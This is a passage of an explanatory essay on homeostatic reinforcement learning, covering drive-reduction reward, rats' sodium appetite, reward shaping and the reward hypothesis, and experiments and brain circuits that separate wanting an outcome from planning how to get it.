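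When an animal has two needs, one can weaken the reward for satisfying the other. Setting n to 4 and m to 2 leaves the single-need example unchanged. But if the animal's water level is also 10 below its setpoint, the dose of sodium that earned 75 earns only about 38. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to experiments in which, for example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The effect depends on the shape of the drive function. If drive were the sum of the two squared distances, the reward for sodium would stay at 75 even when the animal was thirsty.

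The shape of the drive function also matters for Bazzino and colleagues' result. Suppose a rat starts at 75, has a setpoint of 100, and receives successive doses of 5. If drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, the rewards decline steadily, from 225 to 175, 125, 75, 25 and then −25, whereas the rats' dopamine dropped abruptly. If drive is the plain distance, each dose gives a reward of 5 until the rat reaches its setpoint, and the next gives −5, which is closer to what happened. But with plain distance, a starving animal would find a mouthful of food no more rewarding than a slightly hungry one does, and avoiding that was one reason for choosing a curved function. The comparison isn't exact, since dopamine may carry a prediction error and not the reward, but the usual form of the model wouldn't lead one to expect a sharp switch.

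### Why maximizing this reward keeps the body near its setpoint

An agent could in principle collect a lot of drive-reduction reward by making itself ill and then recovering. Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem rules this out for an agent that discounts the future. Write D₀ for the starting drive, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The total discounted reward is:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

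Each later drive appears twice. D₁ comes in once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂, and the rest follow the same pattern. So:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its starting deviation. When γ is below 1, it can increase the total only by reducing the sum in the second bracket, which is the discounted total of all later deviations, so maximizing reward is equivalent to minimizing that sum.

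Here are three ways for an agent to get from 90 to 100 in two steps, again using squared distance.

| Route | Sodium level | Drive after each step | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90, 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Delayed | 90, 90, 100 | 100, 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Detour | 90, 80, 100 | 400, 0 | 60 | 100 |

The detour loses 300 on the first step and regains 400 on the second, but with γ at 0.9 the later gain counts for only 360. Without discounting, all three routes are worth the same, and the agent has no reason to avoid moving toward a dangerous level as long as it comes back. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. That may be part of the reason, though an animal that might die before collecting a reward has reason to discount it anyway.

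The theorem also explains behaviour that Hull's theory could not. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, and the drop in temperature shrank over eight days until it disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, even though this moves the body away from its setpoint. If drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, two small deviations can add up to less drive than one large one. A fall of 2 degrees produces a drive of 4. If the rat first warms by 1 degree, that produces a drive of 1, and the alcohol then leaves it 1 degree too cold, which produces another 1, for a total of 2.

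However, the proof uses no biology, so D could be any quantity. If D measured the distance from a lethal level of sodium, the same algebra would show that maximizing reward keeps the animal as close to that level as possible. The theorem guarantees that the reward is consistent with the drive function, but not that the drive function serves survival.

### What taste contributes

Sodium takes minutes to reach the blood, but dopamine neurons respond to salt on the tongue within seconds. Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace the true effect K with an estimate, K̂, which the animal forms from taste and other mouth sensations. The reward becomes D(H) − D(H + K̂), while the body still changes by K.

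They cite a 1969 experiment as evidence for the split. Thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Only the birds that received water by mouth started pecking the yellow key, but satiety depended on the total amount of water, whichever way it arrived. In the model, water sent straight to the stomach changes H but has a K̂ of zero, so it quenches thirst without rewarding the peck.

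A K̂ of zero can't be the whole account, because Grove and colleagues' mice learned to prefer flavours that came with water or glucose in the stomach. The delayed effects must teach the animal something. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, add a rule for it. After each drink, the estimate moves toward the true effect:

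K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

where ε is a learning rate. The estimate for salt starts above zero before any experience, because depleted rats show a dopamine response to their first infusion of it. The model now contains two prediction errors, one about reward and one about what a taste does to the body. The slow dopamine signals that Grove and colleagues recorded after drinking might be related to the second error, although nobody has tested them against this rule.

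Lithium chloride shows the effect of the estimate because it tastes like table salt to a rat but supplies no sodium. Sodium-depleted rats drink the two equally and largely refuse potassium chloride, which tastes different. Duriez and colleagues adjusted the model until its agents drank as little potassium as real rats do, so that match was expected. They then compared the agents' reward prediction errors with dopamine recordings, which is a fairer test. The prediction errors and dopamine responses were both large for sodium and lithium and close to zero for potassium, and both were smaller over the last five of ten sodium infusions than over the first five. The recordings came from only five or six rats, and averages over five infusions can't distinguish a gradual decline from the sharp drop that Bazzino and colleagues later found.

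In the simulations, an agent that drinks sodium and lithium in equal amounts eventually estimates that a salty drink has about half of sodium's true effect, because half of its drinks don't restore sodium. An agent with access only to lithium lowers its estimate to nearly zero and stops drinking. These predictions would be hard to test in rats because lithium also makes them ill, which would put them off the taste whether or not the drink restored their sodium.

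### Can the model explain the sudden approach to the lever?

Keramati and Gutkin describe two versions of their agent, and only one could value the lever correctly before tasting the salt while sodium-depleted. The model-free version could not, because it stores a value for each action in each combination of bodily state and surroundings. Robinson and Berridge's rats had encountered the lever only when they were not depleted. With the same experience, the model-free agent would have either no stored value for the lever when depleted or a negative one carried over from similar situations.

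The model-based version learns which outcomes follow which events. While replete, it learns that the lever leads to a strong salty taste, from which it estimates a dose of, say, 5. When the lever appears again, it computes the reward from the current sodium level, without any new experience of salt. The reward is −25 at a level of 100 and +75 at 90. This requires a memory linking the lever to the taste, an estimate of the taste's effect on the body, and a reading of the present sodium level. The estimate is the most demanding of these, since a rat that has never lacked sodium has had no opportunity to learn that salt relieves the lack, so the model relies on the innate starting estimate.

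The rats' behaviour doesn't look much like planning, though. The salt had always arrived whatever the rats did, so an agent working out the consequences of its actions would have had no reason to gnaw the lever. As *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) recounts, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that bodily state changes the attraction of a learned cue just as it changes the attraction of the food itself. On that view, the rat re-evaluates the lever as if it were salt and automatically approaches it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) likewise treats salt appetite as a case in which the body modulates an association the animal has already learned.

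Zhang and colleagues turned this idea, which they call incentive salience, into a formula. As Keramati and Gutkin read it, the animal learns a cue's value in some reference state and later multiplies it by a factor that reflects current need. A positive factor can change the size of a negative value but not its sign, so multiplication alone doesn't explain the lever result. Subtracting one drive from another does change the sign. The best account may therefore combine the homeostatic formula for reward with Toates's automatic approach, without any deliberate plan to obtain salt. The distinction between automatic approach and deliberate planning matters because, in other experiments, rats had to eat a food while hungry before they would work harder for it, a requirement known as incentive learning.

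Dopamine's contribution is also unclear. Robinson and Berridge found more Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells, in the midbrain and accumbens of depleted rats. But Duriez and colleagues cite recordings in which dopamine neurons responded to a cue for salt only after the rats had experienced the two together many times while depleted. If that holds for the lever as well, the rats approached it before their dopamine system responded to it as a predictor of reward. Fos builds up over many minutes, so it can't show whether there was a burst of dopamine activity when the lever appeared. Recording dopamine during a depleted rat's first encounter with a previously repulsive cue would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

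### Simulated animals that balance two nutrients

The examples so far use one or two numbers and a handful of actions. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave a similar reward to a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints. Its walled arena contained red and blue balls of food, and each color supplied a different nutrient. A neural network received the animal's posture, its two nutrient levels and the distance to nearby food, and controlled the joints. The reward was 100 times the reduction in squared distance between the nutrient levels and their setpoint, minus small penalties for leaning over and for effort. With this reward, the animal learned to walk and to look for the food it needed.

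The researchers then replaced both foods with a single mixture that had the wrong balance of nutrients, as biologists have done with locusts and other animals. An animal in this situation has to eat too much of one nutrient or too little of the other. Some species stop as close as they can to the ideal intake. Others eat until the excess of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other, and still others eat until they have enough of one nutrient, regardless of the other. The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns. The researchers kept the reward function the same and varied the metabolism, for example by letting a surplus of one nutrient make up for a lack of the other.

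In a further experiment, they kept the metabolism fixed and gave one nutrient up to 16 times as much weight in the drive. As the weight increased, the animals moved from the first pattern toward the third. So an animal may ignore a nutrient because its body discards any surplus or because its reward function gives the nutrient little weight. Watching a real animal eat isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so it isn't enough to recover the animal's reward function.

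The reward in these simulations depends on the state of a simulated body, but the designers still set the rule for calculating it. Yoshida and colleagues chose the setpoint, the weights, the penalties and the metabolism.

### Where the setpoint comes from

Evolution shapes a rat's reward, much as a designer sets the reward in reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin treat the setpoints and the parameters n and m as quantities that evolution has tuned, and don't try to derive them. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that this only postpones the explanation. Standard reinforcement learning takes reward as given. Homeostatic theory derives reward from setpoints but attributes those to evolution, which presupposes living things that maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon want to trace the explanation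 back to the thermodynamics of the first organisms.

A modeller can usefully explain a mouse's thirst by a setpoint without also explaining the origin of life. The objection has more force when applied to the setpoint itself, because a setpoint that nobody can measure independently could fit almost any behaviour.

To explain why animals overeat sweet and fatty foods, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward, regardless of need. Suppose a dose of 5 comes with a bonus of 50. At the setpoint of 100, another dose now earns −25 + 50 = +25, so the agent keeps eating. Keramati and Gutkin show algebraically that, with squared drive, this agent behaves exactly like one with no bonus and a setpoint of 105, or one with no bonus that underestimates its own level by 5. An animal's choices therefore can't show which of the three explanations is correct.

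An independent measurement of the drive function would help. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, mention a proposal that the function follows an animal's chances of survival at each level of a bodily variable. Biologists could estimate those chances without looking at what the animal finds rewarding, then check whether the resulting function predicts its choices. Another approach is physiological. Some neurons in the brainstem become active when sodium runs low, and activating them makes mice consume salt even when they aren't short of sodium. But Duriez and colleagues point out that it isn't known whether such signals represent the sodium level itself or the drive that the model computes from it.

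Measuring the setpoint would also help answer whether a rat can change its own reward function. Eating salt changes H and learning about lithium changes K̂, but these are inputs to the reward function, which stays the same. It is harder to tell whether the function has changed in rats that have gone through several sodium depletions. According to Duriez and colleagues, these rats keep taking extra salt long after their sodium has returned to normal. Depletion may have moved the setpoint or reshaped the drive function, so that the same salt in the same bodily state now produces a different primary reward. Or the rats may have learned to value the taste while their reward function stayed the same. Keramati and Gutkin's model holds the setpoint fixed, although they suggest that letting it change with experience might explain drug tolerance.

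### Is drive reduction a reward or a hint?

Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 dopamine paper, interprets the homeostatic formula differently, as a form of shaping. In machine learning, shaping means adding extra rewards that guide a learner toward good behaviour before the real reward arrives. These extra rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. A program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and earned extra reward for progress, learned to ride in small circles. Andrew Ng and colleagues found a safe way to add such rewards in 1999. The designer gives each state a score φ, called a potential, and adds only the change in φ from one state to the next. These changes cancel out around any circle, so circling earns no extra reward.

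Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that the pleasure of a taste is an early guess at a food's worth, which digestion later confirms or cancels. Dayan then extends the idea to homeostasis, suggesting that the outside world may supply no reward at all, and that evolution may have given animals a potential function that estimates something like expected lifetime from the state of the body. A drink that raises this estimate would produce a positive signal.

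Drive reduction does have the right form, since D(H) − D(H + K) is the change in a potential equal to −D. But with discounting, Ng's guarantee requires the change to be γφ(next) − φ(now), and Keramati and Gutkin's formula leaves out the γ. Their reward therefore splits into two parts:

D₀ − D₁ = (D₀ − γD₁) − (1 − γ)D₁

The first part is shaping, which can speed up learning but can't affect which behaviour is best in the long run. The second is a penalty at every step for being away from the setpoint. For the dose of 5 at a level of 90, with γ at 0.9, the parts are 77.5 and −2.5. Nearly all of the +75 is shaping, but the small penalty makes the direct route in the earlier table better than the detour. If an animal received only the shaping part and no other reward, all ways of behaving would be equally good in the long run.

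The claim that there is no external reward is therefore incomplete for an animal that discounts future reward. It makes better sense as a claim about how the reward signal evolved. Fitness is the external standard, but it arrives too late or too rarely for one animal to learn from, and evolution has supplied a bodily estimate of it. On this reading, the thirsty mouse's primary reward is a kind of forecast of fitness that the mouse didn't have to learn.

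Dayan's account makes a different prediction about artificial sweeteners from Keramati and Gutkin's. In Dayan's simulation, a very sweet flavour with no nutrients gains value quickly and then loses all of it, because the results of digestion ultimately determine its value. With Keramati and Gutkin's bonus T, the flavour remains attractive indefinitely. Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared flavours as the simulation did.

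### Lethal limits and the reward hypothesis

Both accounts assume that one number can sum up how well an animal is doing. The reward hypothesis is the more general claim that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. Michael Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that some reward function matches an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences obey five axioms. Hamidi and Deacon use these axioms to argue that living things are an exception to the hypothesis.

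1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two outcomes, preferring one or being indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
3. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A or C to the same gamble on B or C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A or C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two outcomes shrinks the difference between them by the discount factor γ.

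Hamidi and Deacon say that having several needs isn't enough to break the axioms, since a drive function already combines many needs into one number. Their argument is instead about limits, such as those on blood sodium. An animal can die if its blood sodium goes too high or too low, so staying within the limits is a condition to satisfy, not an amount to maximize. Their example is an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a set limit.

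Some made-up numbers show how such an animal violates independence. Suppose it must keep its daily risk of death at or below 1%.

| Option | Food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Rich patch | 10 | 2% |
| Poor patch | 4 | 0.5% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |

The rich patch exceeds the risk limit, so the animal prefers the poor one. Suppose it now tosses a coin each morning and stays in the burrow on heads. If it goes to the rich patch on tails, it gets 5 units of food on average at a risk of 1%, which is within the limit. If it goes to the poor patch on tails, it averages only 2 units. The animal now prefers the gamble with the rich patch, even though the only change was to add the same chance of staying in the burrow to both options. No reward function can produce this reversal, because averaging two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, always preserves their order.

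The animal's best plan is to visit the rich patch on a random third of days and the poor patch on the rest, which yields 6 units of food at exactly 1% risk. A designer cannot make an agent prefer this mixture to every other plan by subtracting a penalty proportional to risk from its reward. At a penalty of 4 units of food per percentage point, each patch is worth 2, so the agent is indifferent between the best plan and visiting the rich patch every day. With a smaller penalty it always chooses the rich patch, and with a larger one it never does.

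The mathematics is correct for a limit on average risk, but a lethal level of sodium is a different kind of limit. An animal dies the first time its actual sodium gets too high, even if its average over many possible days is safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning can represent this by ending the agent's life and all its future reward, which is how Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals died when a nutrient level went out of range. Such an agent accepts a higher risk of death in exchange for more food. Experiments that offer real animals something like the coin toss could test whether they also make this trade-off or keep to a fixed budget.

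Keramati and Gutkin's model contains no lethal limit. In one simulation, an agent began 30 units from its setpoint, explored at random, and never strayed more than 40 units away in a million trials. They present this as an explanation of how animals avoid deadly states without visiting them. But the model would give no special protection to an animal that dies at a deviation of 35. Hamidi and Deacon have identified a real gap here, even if a different reward function could fill it.

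Their argument about completeness is weaker. Evolution produces grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. But a grasshopper never has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass, so this doesn't make its own preferences incomplete. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that something like natural selection may also operate among patterns of activity inside a brain, but they don't show that this leaves an animal with options it can't compare.

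### Adding the body to the state

Defenders of the reward hypothesis usually reply to examples like salt by including the body in the state, as Barto does. Salt at a sodium level of 90 is then always worth +75, and salt at a level of 100 is always worth −25. Hamidi and Deacon accept this reply for needs whose importance varies with context.

The reply also works for some limits. If an animal must not spend more than an hour a day in the open, the state can include the time it has already spent there, with a penalty for exceeding the hour. A limit on average risk is harder because it depends on what would have happened if chance had gone differently, which a record of the day's events doesn't include.

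The reply works for salt, but it leaves most of the scientific work undone. It shows that some function of body and surroundings fits the animal's preferences, but not which function. The setpoint, the shape of the drive and the estimate of a taste's effect must come from elsewhere. The reply also doesn't explain how the animal comes to act on the function. Robinson and Berridge's rats had never been in the state that the enlarged description calls "lever, sodium at 90", yet they approached the lever at once.

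## How experiments separate wanting an outcome from planning how to get it

A rat that is short of sodium has to register that salt is now worth having, and then it has to find some. Deciding what to pursue is the strategic question, and working out how to get it is the tactical question. A rat can solve one without the other. For example, it may crave salt without knowing which lever delivers it, or know which lever to press but not want the salt.

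Neuroscientists use "strategic" and "tactical" inconsistently, so what an experimenter changed is a better guide to which question a study addresses than the label is. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) call it strategic to decide between eating out and cooking dinner, and tactical to control the knife while slicing food. Their use of "strategic" fits the strategic question, but their use of "tactical" covers only movement and leaves out most planning. Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, define three levels: a goal is a future state that the animal is pursuing, a strategy is a learned link between that outcome and the cue or type of response that leads to it, and an action is a movement. Their "strategy" therefore belongs to the tactical question. *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance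 Goal Pursuit* adds a "system" level to its strategic and tactical ones. Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2020), in *Neuronal Representations of Tactic-Based Sensorimotor Transformations*, use "tactics" for the internal rules by which a monkey turns a cue into an arm movement.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Outcome devaluation changes which outcome an animal wants without changing how it can get it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a typical version. A rat learns one action that earns food pellets and another that earns sucrose solution. The experimenter lets the rat have its fill of one of these foods, then offers it both actions again without delivering any food.

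Suppose a hungry rat can press one lever for a pellet and another for a sip of sucrose, and that a pellet is worth 1 to the rat and a sip 0.8. The rat then eats pellets from a bowl until another pellet is worth 0.

| Learner | Value of pellet lever | Value of sucrose lever | First press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, before the meal | 1 | 0.8 | Pellet lever |
| Model-free, after the meal | 1 | 0.8 | Pellet lever |
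| Planner, after the meal | 0 | 0.8 | Sucrose lever |

Eating the pellets from a bowl doesn't change the values a model-free learner has stored for the levers, whereas a planner uses the pellets' new value and switches levers immediately.

The test only works if the experimenter withholds the food. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5. If the levers still delivered food, the model-free rat would press for a pellet, get a reward of 0, lower that lever's stored value from 1 to 0.5, and switch to the sucrose lever, so after one press it would look like a planner. When neither lever delivers anything, the first press still lowers the pellet lever's value to 0.5, but the next press lowers the sucrose lever's value from 0.8 to 0.4, and the rat goes back to the pellet lever. It keeps dividing its presses between the two, whereas the planner prefers the sucrose lever from the start.

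Rats usually press less for a food they have just eaten their fill of than for a different food. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing for both foods, so it can't explain the difference. A stored value for pressing the pellet lever while full of pellets could explain it, but only in a rat that had already pressed that lever in that condition.

A related test, contingency degradation, keeps the food's value the same but breaks the link between the action and the food. After a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, the experimenter delivers pellets whether or not it presses, and the rat presses less. Mannella and colleagues take this as evidence that rats keep track of what their actions cause. It is weaker evidence of planning than devaluation is, because a model-free learner could also press less. If it stored a value for not pressing, the free pellets would raise that value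 until pressing was no better.

After long training, many rats fail the devaluation test and keep pressing for food they no longer want. This is usually explained as a shift from planning to habit. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, reports that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training but not after 2 or 16. The failure at 2 days came too early to be a habit formed by repetition. Perhaps the rats had learned that pressing was good before they had learned which food it produced.

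Some authors include the test in their definitions of motivation. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defines a behaviour as motivated only if the animal stops working for a devalued goal the first time it gets the chance. This definition is much narrower than the everyday one because it excludes a rat that presses hard out of habit.

### Changing where the outcome is likely to be

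Unlike devaluation, the two-step task keeps the reward the same, always a drop of water, and changes where the rat is likely to find it. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) gave 19 rats a version of this task in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. The rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports, A or B. Port A makes the left outcome port available 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and port B does the reverse. The rat must then enter whichever outcome port is available. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times.

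The informative trials are the ones with an uncommon transition. Suppose every port has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The rat picks A, ends up at the right outcome port against the odds, and gets water. A simple model-free learner credits the choice that came before the water, so the value of A rises to 0.75 and it picks A again. A planner credits the right outcome port, which rises to 0.75, and then works out where each choice leads:

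A = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

B = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

It switches to B, even though picking A has just paid off. Over many trials, the two learners leave different patterns in the data.

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, water | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no water | Switch | Switch |
| Uncommon transition, water | Repeat | Switch |
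| Uncommon transition, no water | Switch | Repeat |

All 19 rats showed the planner's pattern and tended to repeat recent choices regardless of what had happened. Adding model-free learning to the researchers' model of the rats did not improve its predictions.

The pattern rules out the simple model-free learner, but it doesn't prove that the rats imagined anything. A well-practised rat could follow a rule such as "after water on the right, choose B". Rats do seem to use rules of this kind in easier tasks. In *Parallel Representation of Value-Based and Finite State-Based Strategies*, Ito and Doya (2015) analysed 34,459 trials in which seven rats chose between two holes with changing chances of food. The model that best predicted the choices computed no values. It outperformed both a model with stored values and one that estimated the current odds from known possibilities. It had eight internal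 states and moved between them according to the last choice and its result. Ito and Doya interpret these states as beliefs such as "left is better", doubts about those beliefs, and a policy of staying after a win and switching after a loss. An experiment that compares only model-free learning with planning will classify an animal that uses such rules as one or the other.

### From choosing a goal to pursuing it

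O'Reilly and colleagues propose that an animal alternates between goal selection, when it weighs the costs and benefits of its options, and goal engagement, when progress toward the chosen goal dominates. The proposal is motivated partly by the everyday experience that people agonize over which task to start, then spend hours on solitaire without asking whether it is worth it.

They built a simulated rat to show how this could work. It lives in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in four separate places, and begins each run with two needs. If it lacks water and vitamins, representations of water and vegetables both become active. It has learned that the vegetables taste bitter 80% of the time, and this inhibits the plan to approach them, so water becomes the goal. The simulation then maintains that goal while the rat looks for the water's landmark and walks toward it.

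During the walk, dopamine tracks progress:

δ = g(t) · [ L(t) − L(t−1) ]

L is a learned estimate of how close the goal is, and g is how active the goal is. If L rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as the rat approaches the water, an active goal (g = 1) produces a dopamine signal of 0.3. The same walk produces no signal in a rat that isn't pursuing water (g = 0). The full equation adds up this quantity over all goals. When the rat reaches the water, a separate part of the model compares it with what the rat expected.

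O'Reilly and colleagues argue that starting from the goal is easier than projecting each possible action forward to see where it leads, which is how planning is usually described. With three options at each of ten steps, an animal planning forward would have to consider 59,049 sequences. The researchers also doubt that animals other than humans look ahead much at all.

They knew of no direct test of their main claim, that an animal values things differently in the two phases. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Liu and Richmond, in which monkeys had to complete one, two or three steps to earn a reward. Monkeys starting the second step of three were faster and more accurate than monkeys starting the first step of two, although both were two steps from the reward. Ordinary discounting gives the two positions the same value. The result fits the idea that an animal already pursuing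 a goal has momentum, but it might only show that starting any sequence is hard, which wouldn't require a separate way of valuing goals.

### Where the brain answers each question

The hypothalamus monitors many of the body's needs, so a brain region's connections to it are a clue to whether the region helps determine what to pursue or how to get it. *Hypothalamic Interactions with Large-Scale Neural Circuits Underlying Reinforcement Learning and Motivated Behavior* (Averbeck and Murray, 2020) describes two circuits in the primate brain. The ventral circuit, which includes the amygdala, the ventral medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum (mainly the nucleus accumbens), has substantial connections with the hypothalamus. The dorsal circuit, made up of the inferior parietal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum, has very few. This anatomy suggests that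 the ventral circuit is better suited to identifying outcomes worth pursuing and the dorsal circuit to planning how to achieve them.

Experiments that change neuron activity support the hypothalamus's role in wanting an outcome. In *Activation of a lateral hypothalamic-ventral tegmental circuit gates motivation*, Schiffino, Siemian and colleagues (2019) tested mice on a schedule in which each reward took more work than the last. Activating a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus made the mice work harder, and inhibiting the group made them work less. These neurons connect to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons.

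But the hypothalamus both signals needs and affects learning. Rats depend on inhibitory neurons in its lateral part to learn about cues for reward, and the same neurons hinder learning about cues with no immediate bearing on reward. Information about need also spreads beyond the ventral circuit. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions as mice drank until they were no longer thirsty. In thirsty mice, a cue for water set off activity that quickly spread throughout the brain. A region can therefore reflect thirst without having any part in deciding that water is worth pursuing.

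**Ventral striatum.** Rats need both the nucleus accumbens and part of the amygdala to pass the devaluation test with two levers. Mannella and colleagues propose that the amygdala supplies the value of each outcome, the prefrontal cortex represents the outcomes themselves, and the accumbens uses the values to select one as the goal. Gruber and McDonald instead propose that the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the dorsal striatum, selects the goal, while the accumbens plays a supporting role, such as controlling how vigorously an animal acts. Mannella and colleagues object that vigour alone wouldn't determine which of two levers a rat presses, and the lesion results support their objection.

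Koszeghy and Passecker also assign goals to the ventral striatum, partly because of what two patients with depression said when doctors switched on electrodes there. Within a minute, one remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral, and he went the next day. The other said she would like to take up bowling again, which had been a favourite pastime 12 years before. Neither reported that their depression had immediately improved. The remarks are specific, but two remarks without a comparison condition can't show that the stimulation produced these particular goals.

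Inactivating the dorsomedial striatum makes it hard for rats to switch to a new strategy or reverse an old one. Damage to the dorsolateral part disrupts the order of the small movements that make up an action. The review *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes a proposal that ventral parts of the striatum evaluate top-level goals while dorsal parts select and carry out chains of actions.

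Recordings partly support the prediction by O'Reilly and colleagues that ventral neurons would be most active when an animal takes up a goal and when it reaches one. In a T-shaped maze, ventral neurons fired at the start and again near the end, while dorsal neurons fired at various points along the way, particularly at the fork. But a neuron that signalled only expected reward might also respond when a run began and as the food drew near. Ito and Doya found that activity in the dorsomedial striatum reflected the values of individual actions and activity in the ventral striatum reflected the overall value of the situation, which fits the proposal. They also found neurons in the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum that tracked the internal states of their eight-state model, so functions seem to vary gradually across the striatum rather than each belonging to a separate region.

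The **orbitofrontal cortex**, on the underside of the frontal lobes, is the hardest region to classify. O'Reilly and colleagues describe evidence that animals need it to stop working for a devalued outcome, which suggests that it supplies the values they use to choose. Miller and colleagues tested that idea with the two-step task, in which a planner compares the values of the choice ports to decide what to do and updates the values of the outcome ports when it sees whether water arrives.

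Of 477 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters), 36% reflected the value of the outcome port the rat was visiting. Only 7% reflected the difference in value between the two choice ports, and 13% reflected the value of the port the rat had picked. The researchers then silenced the region with light in nine rats. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made the rat's next choice less like a planner's. Silencing it afterwards, up to the next choice, had no detectable effect.

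After silencing, the latest result influenced the next choice as usual, but the results of the two trials before it counted for less. A learner's only record of those earlier trials is its old estimate of an outcome port's value. A simulated planner produced the same pattern when the researchers weakened this old estimate during learning, but a different one when they weakened the influence of value on choice. They conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

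Other experiments suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex has a more direct role in choosing. When mice and monkeys chose between drinks of different flavours, disrupting the region disturbed their choice on the same trial. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* argues that the region computes and compares values. Its role may differ between species, because other researchers found no effect on choice when they silenced the region in rats, even with flavours. Miller and colleagues also suggest that the region helps animals revise their plans, which may happen after an outcome in one task and just before a choice in another. That would explain why experiments that use timing to separate learning from choosing have produced conflicting results.

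Part of the confusion may come from comparing different brain areas that share a name. The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* identifies an area at the outer edge of the orbitofrontal cortex, which monkeys and humans use to link an outcome to the choice that caused it. Monkeys without this area repeat choices they made when rewards were generally plentiful, whether or not those choices produced any of the rewards. In rats, the orbitofrontal cortex may also perform this area's function.

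*Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (2022) cites a study which found that disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex makes people's choices less model-based and more model-free. This suggests that the area contributes to planning but doesn't explain how neurons could plan.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) builds on recordings from mice and monkeys carrying out memorized sequences. Separate groups of prefrontal neurons represented the present, the next step and later steps, all at once. In the proposed network, each neuron represents being at one place at one time. Neurons for neighbouring places at successive times excite each other, and neurons for different places at the same time inhibit each other. These connections reflect the fact that a mouse can't be in two places at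 once or jump across a maze, so activity settles only into patterns that describe a possible route.

The new network receives reward as an input. If someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four, the input goes to the neurons for "restaurant, in two hours" and "cinema, in four hours". The network then settles on a route that passes through both at the right times. If the plans change, the inputs change and the same connections produce a new route. A learner with stored values would have to learn again, and in simulations it failed when the goal moved from trial to trial. A more flexible model coped with that but not with goals that moved during a trial. The new network handled both, and ordinary neural networks trained on such problems arrived at much the same solution.

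The theory fits the effects of prefrontal damage. Animals with this damage can still respond to familiar cues and repeat familiar choices, and mice without a cortex can solve some spatial memory tasks. But animals need the prefrontal cortex to reverse what they have learned, or to adapt when different things are valuable at different times. Nobody has yet shown that prefrontal neurons settle on a new route in this way while an animal plans.

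The network is also the clearest example of separating wanting an outcome from planning how to get it, because its connections hold all its information about the world, while Jensen and colleagues supply the true rewards from outside. A real planner has to find out what the rewards are, and experiments on rats suggest that this is harder than it sounds.

### When a rat has to taste before it can plan

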